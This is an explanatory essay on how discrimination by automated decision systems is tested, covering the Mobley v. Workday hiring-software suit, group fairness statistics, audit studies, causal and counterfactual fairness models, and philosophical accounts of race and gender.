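# What protected categories are, and why it matters for detecting discrimination by algorithms

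## Protected categories and the ways of testing for discrimination

A protected category is a classification of people, such as race, sex or religion, whose use as a basis for decisions is restricted by law or morality. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover age and disability. Social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists have developed several tests for whether a decision-maker discriminates on one of these grounds. They now apply those tests to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or recommends decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or bail.

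Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with software that has no data on their race. The software scores them on their schools, their past jobs and where they live, and Black and white applicants differ on average in all three. It is not obvious what would count as proof that the software discriminates by race.

A lawsuit in San Francisco raises much the same problem. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a human-resources software company. Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 positions through Workday's platform from 2017 on and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than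 an hour later.

Workday says its technology uses only job qualifications and no protected traits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the word "Morehouse" on a résumé could have indicated Mobley's race. They also say that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, so it may reproduce old biases. Workday disputes the claim about training, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Both sides could be right about whether the software uses race, because a program can contain no variable for race and still mark down graduates of Morehouse.

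### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected category, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites a case of each from 2019, both brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. In the disparate treatment case, staff at two shops of a retail chain had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, the agency alleged that a trucking company's physical ability test for applicants had a disparate impact on women.

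An employer can engage in disparate treatment without disliking a group. One who passes over Black applicants because of a guess about their average productivity is still sorting them by race, and Kline and colleagues point out that the Civil Rights Act prohibits this too.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, "such as a protected trait", because of the number and speed of the rejections and the allegation that the training data was biased. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim about proxies to proceed. Proxies are traits that are not the protected category but carry information about it, such as a gap in someone's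 employment history as a sign of disability or illness. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class. The court will hear that request on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether anyone discriminated.

At the 2024 hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly supplies employers with a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing what it does. The court used the example to show that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in such a case unless vendors could be. The imagined tool has no race variable. Perhaps the example looks so clear because the vendor knows what the tool does, so one can say that the vendor is using colleges to exclude Black people. When software learns a ranking from past hiring data, there is no such plan to point to.

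Some plaintiffs plead both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In a similar suit over hiring software, an applicant named Harper makes both claims on the same facts, according to Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*. He alleges that the employer's system scored applications on schools, home zip codes and employment history, and that these stood in for race.

Everyone has a race and a sex, so these categories sort the whole population. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the term "protected groups", which lawyers and engineers often use, because it suggests that only some people have the relevant attribute. The man whom the retail chain turned away could complain of sex discrimination just as a woman could. (US age discrimination law is an exception, since it protects only people of 40 and over.)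 A test for race discrimination therefore compares people in different positions within one classification, and whoever runs the test needs some idea of what being in one position rather than another means.

### Statistical comparisons of groups

The cheapest tests use records of past decisions. An analyst sorts people by race or sex and checks whether some statistic is the same for each group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) sorts the many proposed statistics into three families, described below using hiring as an example.

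- **Equal selection rates:** the system accepts the same share of applicants from each group.
- **Equal error rates:** among applicants who would do the job well, the system wrongly rejects the same share of each group, and among those who would not, it wrongly accepts the same share.
- **Calibration:** among applicants with the same score, the same share of each group turns out to do the job well.

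Analysts often relax the requirement that selection rates be equal across groups. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US disparate impact law, they check whether one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's.

In general, no system can satisfy all three together, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would do the job well. A flawless system picks exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group and its predictions mean the same thing for both. But it selects 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, which falls far short of the four-fifths rule. If the system must instead select 45 people from each group, it has to pass over 15 good candidates in the first and accept 15 poor ones in the second, so its error rates differ between the groups.

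Equal error rates and calibration also conflict in real systems, which make mistakes. Carey and Wu report that a score can be both calibrated and balanced in its errors only if the groups have the same underlying rate of success or the score predicts perfectly. The conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica showed that the tool's false positive rates differed by race. Other researchers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for each group. Both sides had correct numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered.

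It is also hard to tell from records what caused a gap between groups, because researchers typically know less about applicants than employers do. A Black and a white applicant who look alike in a dataset may have looked quite different to the employer, so the gap could come from race or from something the employer observed and the researcher did not.

### Audit studies

An audit study avoids this problem by using fictitious applicants. The experimenter presents decision-makers with matched applicants who differ in a sign of race, sex or another protected category, and counts how often each kind succeeds. Early labor-market audits sent pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are alike in everything an employer might notice, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may behave in ways that produce the expected result. Using written applications instead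 of actors avoids both problems.

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They adapted the résumés from real ones and graded each as higher or lower quality. They sent four résumés for most advertisements, two of each grade, and within each grade they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

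To choose the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess a person's race from each name, and dropped names that many people did not associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black by frequency.

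Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 percent. The difference of 3.2 percentage points means white names received 50 percent more callbacks, an increase equal to that from an estimated eight additional years of experience. Better credentials also helped Black applicants less. A higher-quality résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most employers called nobody, but they favored white applicants for about 8.4 percent of job advertisements and Black applicants for 3.5 percent.

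Kline and colleagues later ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a relative gap of about 9 percent. The earlier study found a relative gap of 50 percent, partly because its employers contacted a much smaller share of applicants overall. In percentage points the gaps are closer, at roughly 2 in the larger study and 3.2 in the earlier one. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large firms may discriminate less.

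Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to each company to compare employers as well. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap for sex was close to zero because some firms favored men and others favored women. The gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a firm's hiring website, which the researchers take as a sign that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns the companies' systems as they were several years ago.

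Strictly, both experiments measure the effect of names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge this and ask whether employers might have been reacting to social class rather than race. They found little relationship between the callback rate for a first name and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference in callbacks between first names associated with the same race and sex. These checks make it likely that employers were responding to the race they inferred from the names. They don't establish exactly what employers infer about an applicant when they infer race from a name.

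### What the tests take for granted

Researchers who cannot run an experiment may use a causal model, a set of variables with arrows and equations stating how each responds to changes in the others. They include race or sex as a variable and work out whether the decision would have been different if that variable had taken another value. Several fairness criteria for machine learning, including counterfactual fairness, take this form. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) observes that audit studies and these criteria share the idea that a person suffers direct race discrimination only if her race caused her to be treated worse. The paper also finds this idea in US law, where the Supreme Court in 2020 read the words "because of" in Title VII as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

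That instruction is hard to follow with the hiring software. An auditor could replace the name on Mobley's résumé with a distinctively white one and run it again. If the software ignores names, the score will not change, and the auditor might report that race made no difference. Suppose the auditor replaces Morehouse with a college of similar standing whose students are mostly white, and the score goes up. People will disagree about whether the auditor has found race discrimination or has changed the applicant's education and left his race alone.

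Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signaling race by listing membership in a minority organization, but chose names because they felt that such an affiliation would "convey more than race". The decision was sensible, but it assumes a boundary between what belongs to race and what goes beyond it. Statistical comparisons make weaker assumptions, since they do not require anyone to imagine a person's race changed. Even so, someone has to assign people to groups and decide which differences between the groups are legitimate qualifications and which are part of the problem.

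Each of these tests depends on some view of what a racial group or a sex is, but the people who design them seldom state it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made this complaint about machine learning, where researchers have argued at length about how to define fairness between groups but have hardly discussed what the groups are. In their view, many supposed effects of race and sex are part of what these categories are, so a model that changes the category and holds the rest fixed misdescribes it. They also think nobody can say what makes discrimination wrong without explaining what these categories consist of. Defenders of causal tests have mostly replied by changing something narrower than race. Greiner and Rubin use the perception of race, Sen and Wasow its components, and Weinberger its signals. Mossé and colleagues accept that race is a social construction but still treat it as a cause, by taking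 it to be a higher-level description of many smaller facts about a person.

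## How causal models represent a protected attribute

Papers on causal models of discrimination often cite a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers found that the university had admitted 44 percent of the men who applied but only 35 percent of the women. When they compared men and women within each department, the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at a slightly higher rate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain that women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

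Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so the numbers alone cannot settle whether Berkeley discriminated. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the most widely used theory of causal models, starts instead with a diagram of how the numbers came about. It has three arrows:

- Sex → Department
- Department → Admission
- Sex → Admission

In this model, sex affects admission both through the department a person applies to and directly. Pearl takes the direct route to represent intentional discrimination. On this view, the department-by-department comparison is the relevant one, because it blocks the route through department.

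### A small admissions model

An invented university with two departments shows how the method works in detail.

| | Maths | History | Whole university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men applying to | 70% | 30% | |
| Share of those men admitted | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Share of women applying to | 30% | 70% | |
| Share of those women admitted | 55% | 30% | 37.5% |

The university admits 51 percent of male applicants (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) and 37.5 percent of female applicants (0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 30), a gap of 13.5 percentage points. Unlike Berkeley's gap, this one does not disappear when each department is considered separately, because Maths admits 60 percent of men and 55 percent of women.

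The table becomes a causal model once each variable has a structural equation, which determines that variable's value from the variables that affect it.

- S (sex) is man or woman. Nothing else in the model affects it.
- D (department) is Maths if L is below 0.7 for a man or below 0.3 for a woman. Otherwise it is History.
- A (admission) is yes if F is below 0.60 for a man in Maths, below 0.55 for a woman in Maths, or below 0.30 for anyone in History. Otherwise it is no.

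L and F are background variables, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. L measures how far an applicant leans away from Maths, and F how weak the application is. Applicants' values of each are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L and F are independent of each other and of sex. So 70 percent of men have an L below 0.7 and apply to Maths, as in the table.

The diagram has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's equation includes the first. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one. This model has no arrow from L to A, so a liking for Maths affects a person's chances only by leading her to apply there.

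An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For do(S = woman), one replaces the equation for S with the value "woman" for every applicant, then recalculates D and A using each applicant's original L and F. Under this intervention, 30 percent of applicants choose Maths and 37.5 percent are admitted, which is also the admission rate among actual women. The two rates agree because the model has no outside factor connected with both sex and admission. They could differ in a model with such a factor.

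Deleting one equation while keeping the rest makes sense only if each mechanism can change without changing the others, an assumption called modularity. Under do(S = woman), the rules by which people choose departments and the university admits them stay fixed, even though many applicants move from Maths to History. If schools began to encourage girls in maths, and women came to apply to Maths as often as men, modularity implies that the Maths department would still favor men by 5 points. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that social categories satisfy modularity, but every measure described below relies on it.

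### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of sex on admission is the part that bypasses department, and the indirect effect is the part that runs through department. One way to isolate the direct effect is to intervene on both sex and department. If everyone were assigned to Maths, the admission rate would be 60 percent if they were all men and 55 percent if they were all women. If everyone were assigned to History, it would be 30 percent either way. Researchers call these differences, 5 percentage points in Maths and 0 in History, controlled direct effects.

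To get one figure for the whole university, an analyst has to decide how to spread applicants over the departments. The natural direct effect uses the choices people would make under one value of S. Suppose all applicants choose departments as men do, but the university treats them all as women. Maths then receives 70 percent of applicants and admits 55 percent of them, and History admits 30 percent of the rest, so 47.5 percent get in. Write A(woman, D(man)) for the decision on someone whom the university treats as a woman but who is in the department he would have chosen as a man. The natural direct effect is then

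P(A(man, D(man)) = yes) − P(A(woman, D(man)) = yes) = 51 − 47.5 = 3.5 points.

If the applicants now also choose departments as women do, the admission rate falls from 47.5 to 37.5 percent. This 10-point drop is the natural indirect effect, and together with the 3.5 points it accounts for the whole gap. Nobody could be in the intermediate situation, counting as a man for one purpose and as a woman for another. Plečko and Bareinboim accept this, but an analyst can still calculate a definite answer, because modularity allows sex to be changed in one equation and not in another.

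The split also depends on which group's choices of department are used as the baseline. With women's choices, the direct effect is only 1.5 points (0.3 × 5), because fewer women apply to Maths, where the bias is, and the indirect effect is 12. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two versions, which gives a direct effect of 2.5 and an indirect effect of 11. This is reasonable but only a convention, so three analysts could agree on every number in the table and still give a court three different figures for the direct effect.

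Separating the routes is still useful because overall admission rates can't show which route produced a disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two universities that each admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. One ignores sex, but 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments, which admit 80 percent of applicants, while the arts departments admit 10 percent. The other ignores department and favors men by 14 points.

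A direct effect is still an average, so opposite effects on different groups can cancel out. In another of their examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the natural direct effect of sex is zero, even though sex affects every applicant's chances.

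### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, put the question about individuals instead. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, once the change has carried through to everything that group membership causes. In the letters of the admissions example, their criterion is

P(A(s) = yes | S = s, D = d) = P(A(s′) = yes | S = s, D = d),

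where A(s′) is the decision after an intervention sets sex to s′. The equation must hold for every sex s, every alternative s′ and every department d. Both sides concern the same people, namely those who actually have sex s and applied to department d.

Checking the criterion takes three steps, shown here for a woman who applied to History, where her chance of admission is 30 percent. The first step, abduction, is to infer her background variables from the known facts about her. Since she is a woman and did not choose Maths, her L must be at least 0.3. Her choice of department gives no information about F. The second step, action, is the intervention that replaces "woman" with "man". The third step, prediction, is to work through the remaining equations with the same L and F. As a man, she would apply to Maths if her L were below 0.7. Her L is between 0.3 and 1, and four-sevenths of that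 range is below 0.7, so there is a 57 percent chance that she would have applied to Maths. Her overall chance of admission would be 4/7 × 60 + 3/7 × 30, or about 47 percent. The university fails the test because this differs from her actual chance of 30 percent.

Now suppose the university forbids Maths to consider sex, and Maths admits 60 percent of both men and women. Admission then depends only on department and the strength of the application, so the direct effect of sex is zero under every definition. The university still admits 51 percent of men and only 39 percent of women. The woman in History still has a 30 percent chance of admission, and would still have a 47 percent chance if she were a man. This rule therefore passes a direct-effect test but fails counterfactual fairness.

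People will disagree about which verdict is right, depending on whether they think the university should be held responsible for whatever led women to choose History. Kusner and colleagues take the stricter view, arguing that even when an outcome such as loan repayment is measured perfectly, a protected attribute may affect it because society penalizes people for things outside their control.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, which in the example are L and F. The university would pass if it judged applications by F alone, with the same cut-off in both departments. It could even use L, which would mean comparing each woman's leaning toward Maths with other women's, and each man's with other men's.

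Leaving the protected attribute out of the data can make matters worse, though, because working out someone's L requires knowing that person's sex. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone will overcharge people of that race. If it includes race in a simple linear model, it can isolate the part of the preference for red that reflects aggressive driving, and its prices are then counterfactually fair.

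"Counterfactual Fairness" uses a causal model to predict first-year grades from survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The model assumes that race and sex affected every score in the data, so the paper infers a hidden variable, "knowledge", that race and sex do not affect, and predicts grades from that. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out only those two. The loss of accuracy is small, but the predictions are fair only if the causal model is true, which the experiment assumed.

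### Disputes about the criterion

In counterfactual fairness, changing the protected attribute also changes whatever it affects, but many descriptions wrongly hold everything else fixed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a loan decision that should stay the same if the applicant's race or gender differed, "provided all other attributes remain constant". Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use similar words in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, though their formula is correct. The mistake matters because the department-only rule passes if the woman in History must stay in History when she becomes a man. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) say explicitly that one cannot just change the attribute and leave everything else fixed. They note that gender affects people's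 job opportunities, so a loan applicant of a different gender would probably have had a different income.

A more serious difficulty is that the figure of 47 percent depends on the equation for D, which implies that every woman who chose Maths would also have chosen it as a man. No admissions record could confirm this, and other equations fit the table just as well. If a woman's choice were independent of the choice she would have made as a man, the woman in History would have had a 51 percent chance of admission as a man. If all the women in History would have chosen Maths as men, and all the women in Maths would have chosen History, her chance would have been 60 percent.

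Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this problem is general. Whenever some variable lies between the protected attribute and the decision, data and a complete diagram are not enough to determine whether a rule is counterfactually fair, and one needs the equations themselves. Natural direct and indirect effects are easier to obtain, and in the example they can be calculated from the rates in the table. Kusner and colleagues concede that assumptions about the equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments. Rho and colleagues respond by calculating the range of answers compatible with the data. For the woman in History, that range is 47 to 60 percent. Every value is above 30 percent, so the university fails the test whichever equations are true, though the size of the unfairness remains uncertain.

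Plečko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary company that satisfies counterfactual fairness while paying men more than women for the same work. Women there do better work on average, and a biased executive gives men extra pay that exactly cancels the difference. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, because as a man she would have done worse work and received the extra pay. A direct-effect test would catch this bias but misses the department-only rule, which counterfactual fairness catches, so neither test can replace the other.

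Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, question whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to equal selection rates, which need no causal model. They argue that a counterfactually fair rule selects the same share of each group, and that anyone can trivially modify a rule with equal selection rates to make it counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that for any rule with equal selection rates, there is a causal model that fits the data and in which the rule is not counterfactually fair.

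The admissions example supports each of them on one point. In that example, sex is unrelated to the background variables, so a rule that would treat each person the same if their sex were different must select equal shares of men and women. But a rule can select equal shares without treating each person the same in this way. Suppose the university admits every woman who applies to Maths, uses a lottery to admit three in seven of the men who apply there, and rejects everyone who applies to History. It admits 30 percent of each sex, but a woman who applies to Maths is certain of a place and would have had only a 43 percent chance as a man.

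### Choosing which routes count

Path-specific criteria can fall between direct-effect tests, which permit any effect of sex that runs through department, and counterfactual fairness, which permits no effect of sex at all. An analyst lists the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision that she considers unfair, and requires the effect along each to be zero. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) traces this idea to Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019).

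Suppose the invented university also reads letters of reference, and schoolteachers write less warmly about girls than about boys of the same ability. Sex can now affect admission by three routes, which are directly, through choice of department and through the letters. An analyst might think the university may rely on an applicant's choice of department but not on a biased letter. To test the admission rule by that standard, the analyst keeps the woman's application in History, replaces her letter with the one her teacher would have written about a boy, and has the university treat her as a man. If her chance of admission changes, the rule fails. The calculation works the same way whichever routes the analyst picks, so the moral question of which ones to pick can't be settled mathematically.

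Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a general template for such questions. It sorts variables into four groups: the protected attribute X; the outcome Y; the mediators W, which X may affect and which may in turn affect Y; and the confounders Z, which X does not affect but which may be associated with it. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, X is race and Y is the prediction. The mediators are juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge, and the confounders are age and sex. The analyst does not need to specify how the variables within a group affect one another, because this does not change the average effects.

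The template divides a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious part comes from the confounders. Suppose the women who apply to the invented university are older on average than the men, for historical reasons, and both departments prefer younger applicants. Women will then get in less often partly because of their age, even though being a woman does not make anyone older. Despite its name, a spurious effect may still be harmful. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of lenders who reject applications from certain zip codes, in places where location and race are correlated.

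Counterfactual fairness does not account for spurious effects. Kusner and colleagues say that anything that causes a protected attribute, as a mother's race causes her child's, should normally be protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim answer that history produces many associations that nobody can trace to a cause in the data. In the COMPAS records, for instance, race is associated with both age and sex.

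They also connect their three effects to US law, treating a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. They treat indirect and spurious effects as evidence of disparate impact, unless the effects run through variables that the decision-maker may use out of "business necessity", the legal defense that a practice is relevant to the job. All 13.5 points of the invented university's gap are suspect unless choice of department counts as a necessity, in which case only the direct part is suspect (2.5 points by their averaging method). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the direct effect captures what Title VII forbids. The statute also covers cases in which sex was a "motivating factor" alongside others.

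### Recent uses

Researchers were still building on these definitions in 2025. Rho and colleagues applied the definitions of direct, indirect and spurious effects to COMPAS and found a positive spurious effect on the risk score for African-American defendants. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) uses the standard fairness model to generate artificial health data with a large language model. Counterfactual situation testing, an audit method, builds on the steps of abduction, action and prediction.

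Ceragioli and Primiero turned counterfactual fairness into a set of logical rules for checking a classifier whose workings are hidden. They keep all the features that the protected attribute does not affect and drop the rest. In one example, they change a loan applicant from married to divorced. They drop his income and work experience, which marital status may affect, and keep his gender, test score and degree. The classifier passes the check because it gives him a 60 percent chance of a loan whether he is married or divorced.

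Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, tried to remove the need for users to supply a causal model. They generated roughly 1.5 million random causal models, each with an artificial protected attribute. From each model they produced two sets of outcomes, one with the model intact and one with every arrow out of the attribute removed. They then trained a neural network to predict the second set from data produced by the intact model. Given a real dataset, the network predicts what the outcomes would be without the attribute's influence. Its predictions still depend on the kinds of causal model used in training.

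### One node with arrows going out

All of these methods represent the protected attribute as a single variable with arrows leading to whatever it affects. They also assume that one can set this variable without changing the other equations. Plečko and Bareinboim say that no one intends to literally set a person's race or sex, but that the effect of doing so has a clear meaning once there is a model. Kusner and colleagues describe such an intervention as shorthand for many more specific ones, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes.

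The methods also assume that the attribute remains the same thing when its effects change. If the arrow from sex to department is cut in the invented university, men and women apply to Maths equally often, but the model still contains a variable S with the values "man" and "woman", and Maths still favors men by 5 points. Robertson and colleagues go further by removing every effect of the attribute and treating what is left as the same attribute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see this as a substantial claim about society, because it implies that being a woman would mean what it means now even if nobody associated some subjects with women and others with men.

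## The difference between causing and constituting a social category

This objection depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. When a rock breaks a window, the throw comes before the breakage, and it would still have been a throw if the rock had missed. A water molecule, by contrast, is made up of one oxygen atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms, and it never exists apart from them. This is a constitutive relation, in which some facts make a thing what it is rather than bring it about.

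Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give several everyday examples, including the water molecule. Academic departments, a student population and an educational mission constitute a university rather than cause it. Similarly, August is by definition a summer month in the Northern Hemisphere, so it does not cause summer there.

People easily confuse the two relations, since the word "because" can express either. Suppose someone asks why a certain college is a university. It may be true both that it is a university because a rich merchant left it the money for new departments, and that it is a university because it teaches students in many departments. The first answer gives a cause, while the second gives part of what being a university consists in.

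A window is still a window if nobody throws a rock at it, because the throw would only cause it to break, but a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, because the atom is one of its constituents. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that race and sex can change in a similar way to the molecule, so it matters a lot which features of social life constitute these categories.

### Categories and their members

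Someone who asks what constitutes a race may want to know what makes the category the kind of thing it is, or what makes a particular person a member of it.

Ownership is a simpler case. *Social Ontology* (Epstein, 2025) discusses Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 theory that property arises from tacit agreement, and that societies can therefore have different rules about who owns what. In some societies, a hunter who catches an animal on someone else's land owns the animal, while in others the landowner does. Where the hunter owns it, he does so because he caught it. But catching it makes him the owner only because of the agreement, which he may never have thought about.

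A feature can also help constitute a category even if some members lack it. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, gives the example of the Jewish people, who have a particular form of life although not all Jews are observant. Someone with a Jewish mother is Jewish whether or not she follows the practices. Similarly, an association between men and mathematics might be part of what it is to be a woman in some society, even for women there who study mathematics.

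### Haslanger and Ásta on membership

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, defines gender as a social position. She uses "female" for a person's sex and "woman" for her gender. A person is a woman if and only if she meets three conditions:

1. People regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. Under the dominant ideology of her society, these features mark her as someone who ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
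3. Her meeting the first two conditions plays a role in making her subordinate in at least one respect, for example economically or legally.

The first condition concerns what people perceive or imagine, so someone could meet it without having a female body. The second can be met even if no one thinks of the positions as subordinate. For example, people might sincerely describe staying at home with children as an honor. The third requires a connection between how people see a woman's body and how she fares, and she can meet it while being rich and powerful overall. The definition of a man is parallel, with a male body and privilege in place of a female body and subordination.

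Haslanger treats race in much the same way. A group is racialized if people take its members' bodies as evidence of ancestry in a certain region, the local ideology assigns them a higher or lower social position on that basis, and this helps keep them in that position. White Americans are therefore racialized, just as Black Americans are. Italians, Germans and the Irish were once racialized in the United States but no longer are.

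These definitions include causal relations. In the third condition, being seen as female contributes to being subordinate. But Haslanger cannot say that being a woman causes someone to become subordinate, because by her definition nobody is a woman until she is subordinate.

It follows that a female who is not subordinate in any such way is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and says that feminism should aim for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. She was proposing a concept that would be useful for fighting injustice. Her definition would be hard to believe as an account of how people use the word, and she offered to use different words if others insisted on keeping these. A definition chosen for that purpose cannot by itself show that causal models get sex wrong, since the people who build them may have a different concept in mind. In her 2019 work,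 Haslanger goes further and presents hierarchy as part of what race is in the contemporary United States.

The philosopher Ásta holds that other people confer social properties on us. In a review of Ásta's book, Tsou gives the example of a baseball pitch, which becomes a strike when the umpire judges it to be one during a game. The umpire is trying to track the path of the ball, which Ásta calls the base property. If the umpire misjudges the path and calls a strike, the pitch still counts as a strike. Similarly, a person could have the status of a woman among her colleagues because they take her to have a certain kind of body, whether or not they are right.

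Ásta requires only that the status constrain or enable what the person can do, whereas Haslanger requires it to be low or high. Conferral suits some categories better than others. A factory owner belongs to the owning class because of what he owns, even if everyone takes him for a worker.

### Thin and thick constructionism

Many philosophers agree that race is socially constructed but disagree about what this means. Thin constructionists hold that a person's race depends only on looks and ancestry, and that social practice gives these their importance. Thick constructionists hold that social facts are also part of the category itself. Mossé and colleagues describe three thick accounts of what an individual's race consists in:

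- **Paul Taylor** includes appearance, ancestry and a person's position in the social conditions that go with them statistically, such as employment, insurance and housing.
- **Ian Haney-López** names chance, context and choice. Chance covers ancestry and bodily form, context is the contemporary social setting, and choice covers everyday decisions.
- **Charles Mills** lists seven criteria: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's own awareness of that ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification.

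If race is only looks and ancestry, as on a thin account, then an applicant's neighborhood is separate from his race, even if the two are closely correlated. But if Taylor's thick account is right, housing is part of what constitutes the applicant's race, and the hiring software may be acting on race itself when it marks down certain neighborhoods.

The labels are not firm, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* classifies Mills as a thin constructionist. Perhaps his classification depends on how much weight one gives the first two items on his list.

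Constructionists also disagree about which social facts matter. Haslanger picks out hierarchy. Chike Jeffers accepts that unequal power created races but thinks they could survive in an equal society as groups with distinctive cultures. He thinks an account based only on subordination leaves out that "there is also joy in blackness."

### Biological realism and skepticism

Quayshawn Spencer argues that races, in one important sense of the word, are biological populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the racial categories of the US Office of Management and Budget, which Americans commonly use to report their race. He argues that these categories match five "human continental populations" that geneticists have identified. Because the populations have a place in successful science, he counts them as biologically real.

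Spencer's view is much more modest than older biological theories, which held that each race had an inherited nature that explained its members' behavior. He also accepts that "race" has other meanings. His populations could therefore exist alongside the social groups Haslanger describes.

Critics of genetic accounts of race commonly object that the number of groups depends on the scientist. A program told to find four clusters of genetically similar people will produce European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, but one told to find two will produce only African and Amerindian groups. Defenders reply that the boundaries between species are also vague, and biologists still find species useful. *Metaphysics of Race* (Kalewold, 2024) surveys the debate and argues against biological realism. Haslanger objects that Spencer gives too much weight to the state's categories and too little to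 the many other uses of race in ordinary life. Her objection seems more important for a study of discrimination. Even if Spencer is right about the populations, it does not follow that an employer who avoids graduates of historically Black colleges is responding to anything genetic.

Skeptics about race, such as Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack, deny that races exist. They argue that the word "race" could only refer to discrete groups with a shared biology, and that the groups people call races do not fit that description. Zack considers essences, geography, visible traits, genes and genealogy, and finds that none of them divides people into the familiar races. Groups isolated enough to share distinctive genes would be ones like the Amish, whom people do not usually call a race. Appiah later came to accept that racial labels create real social identities when people apply them to others,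 identify with them and treat one another accordingly, but he still denies that the races themselves are real.

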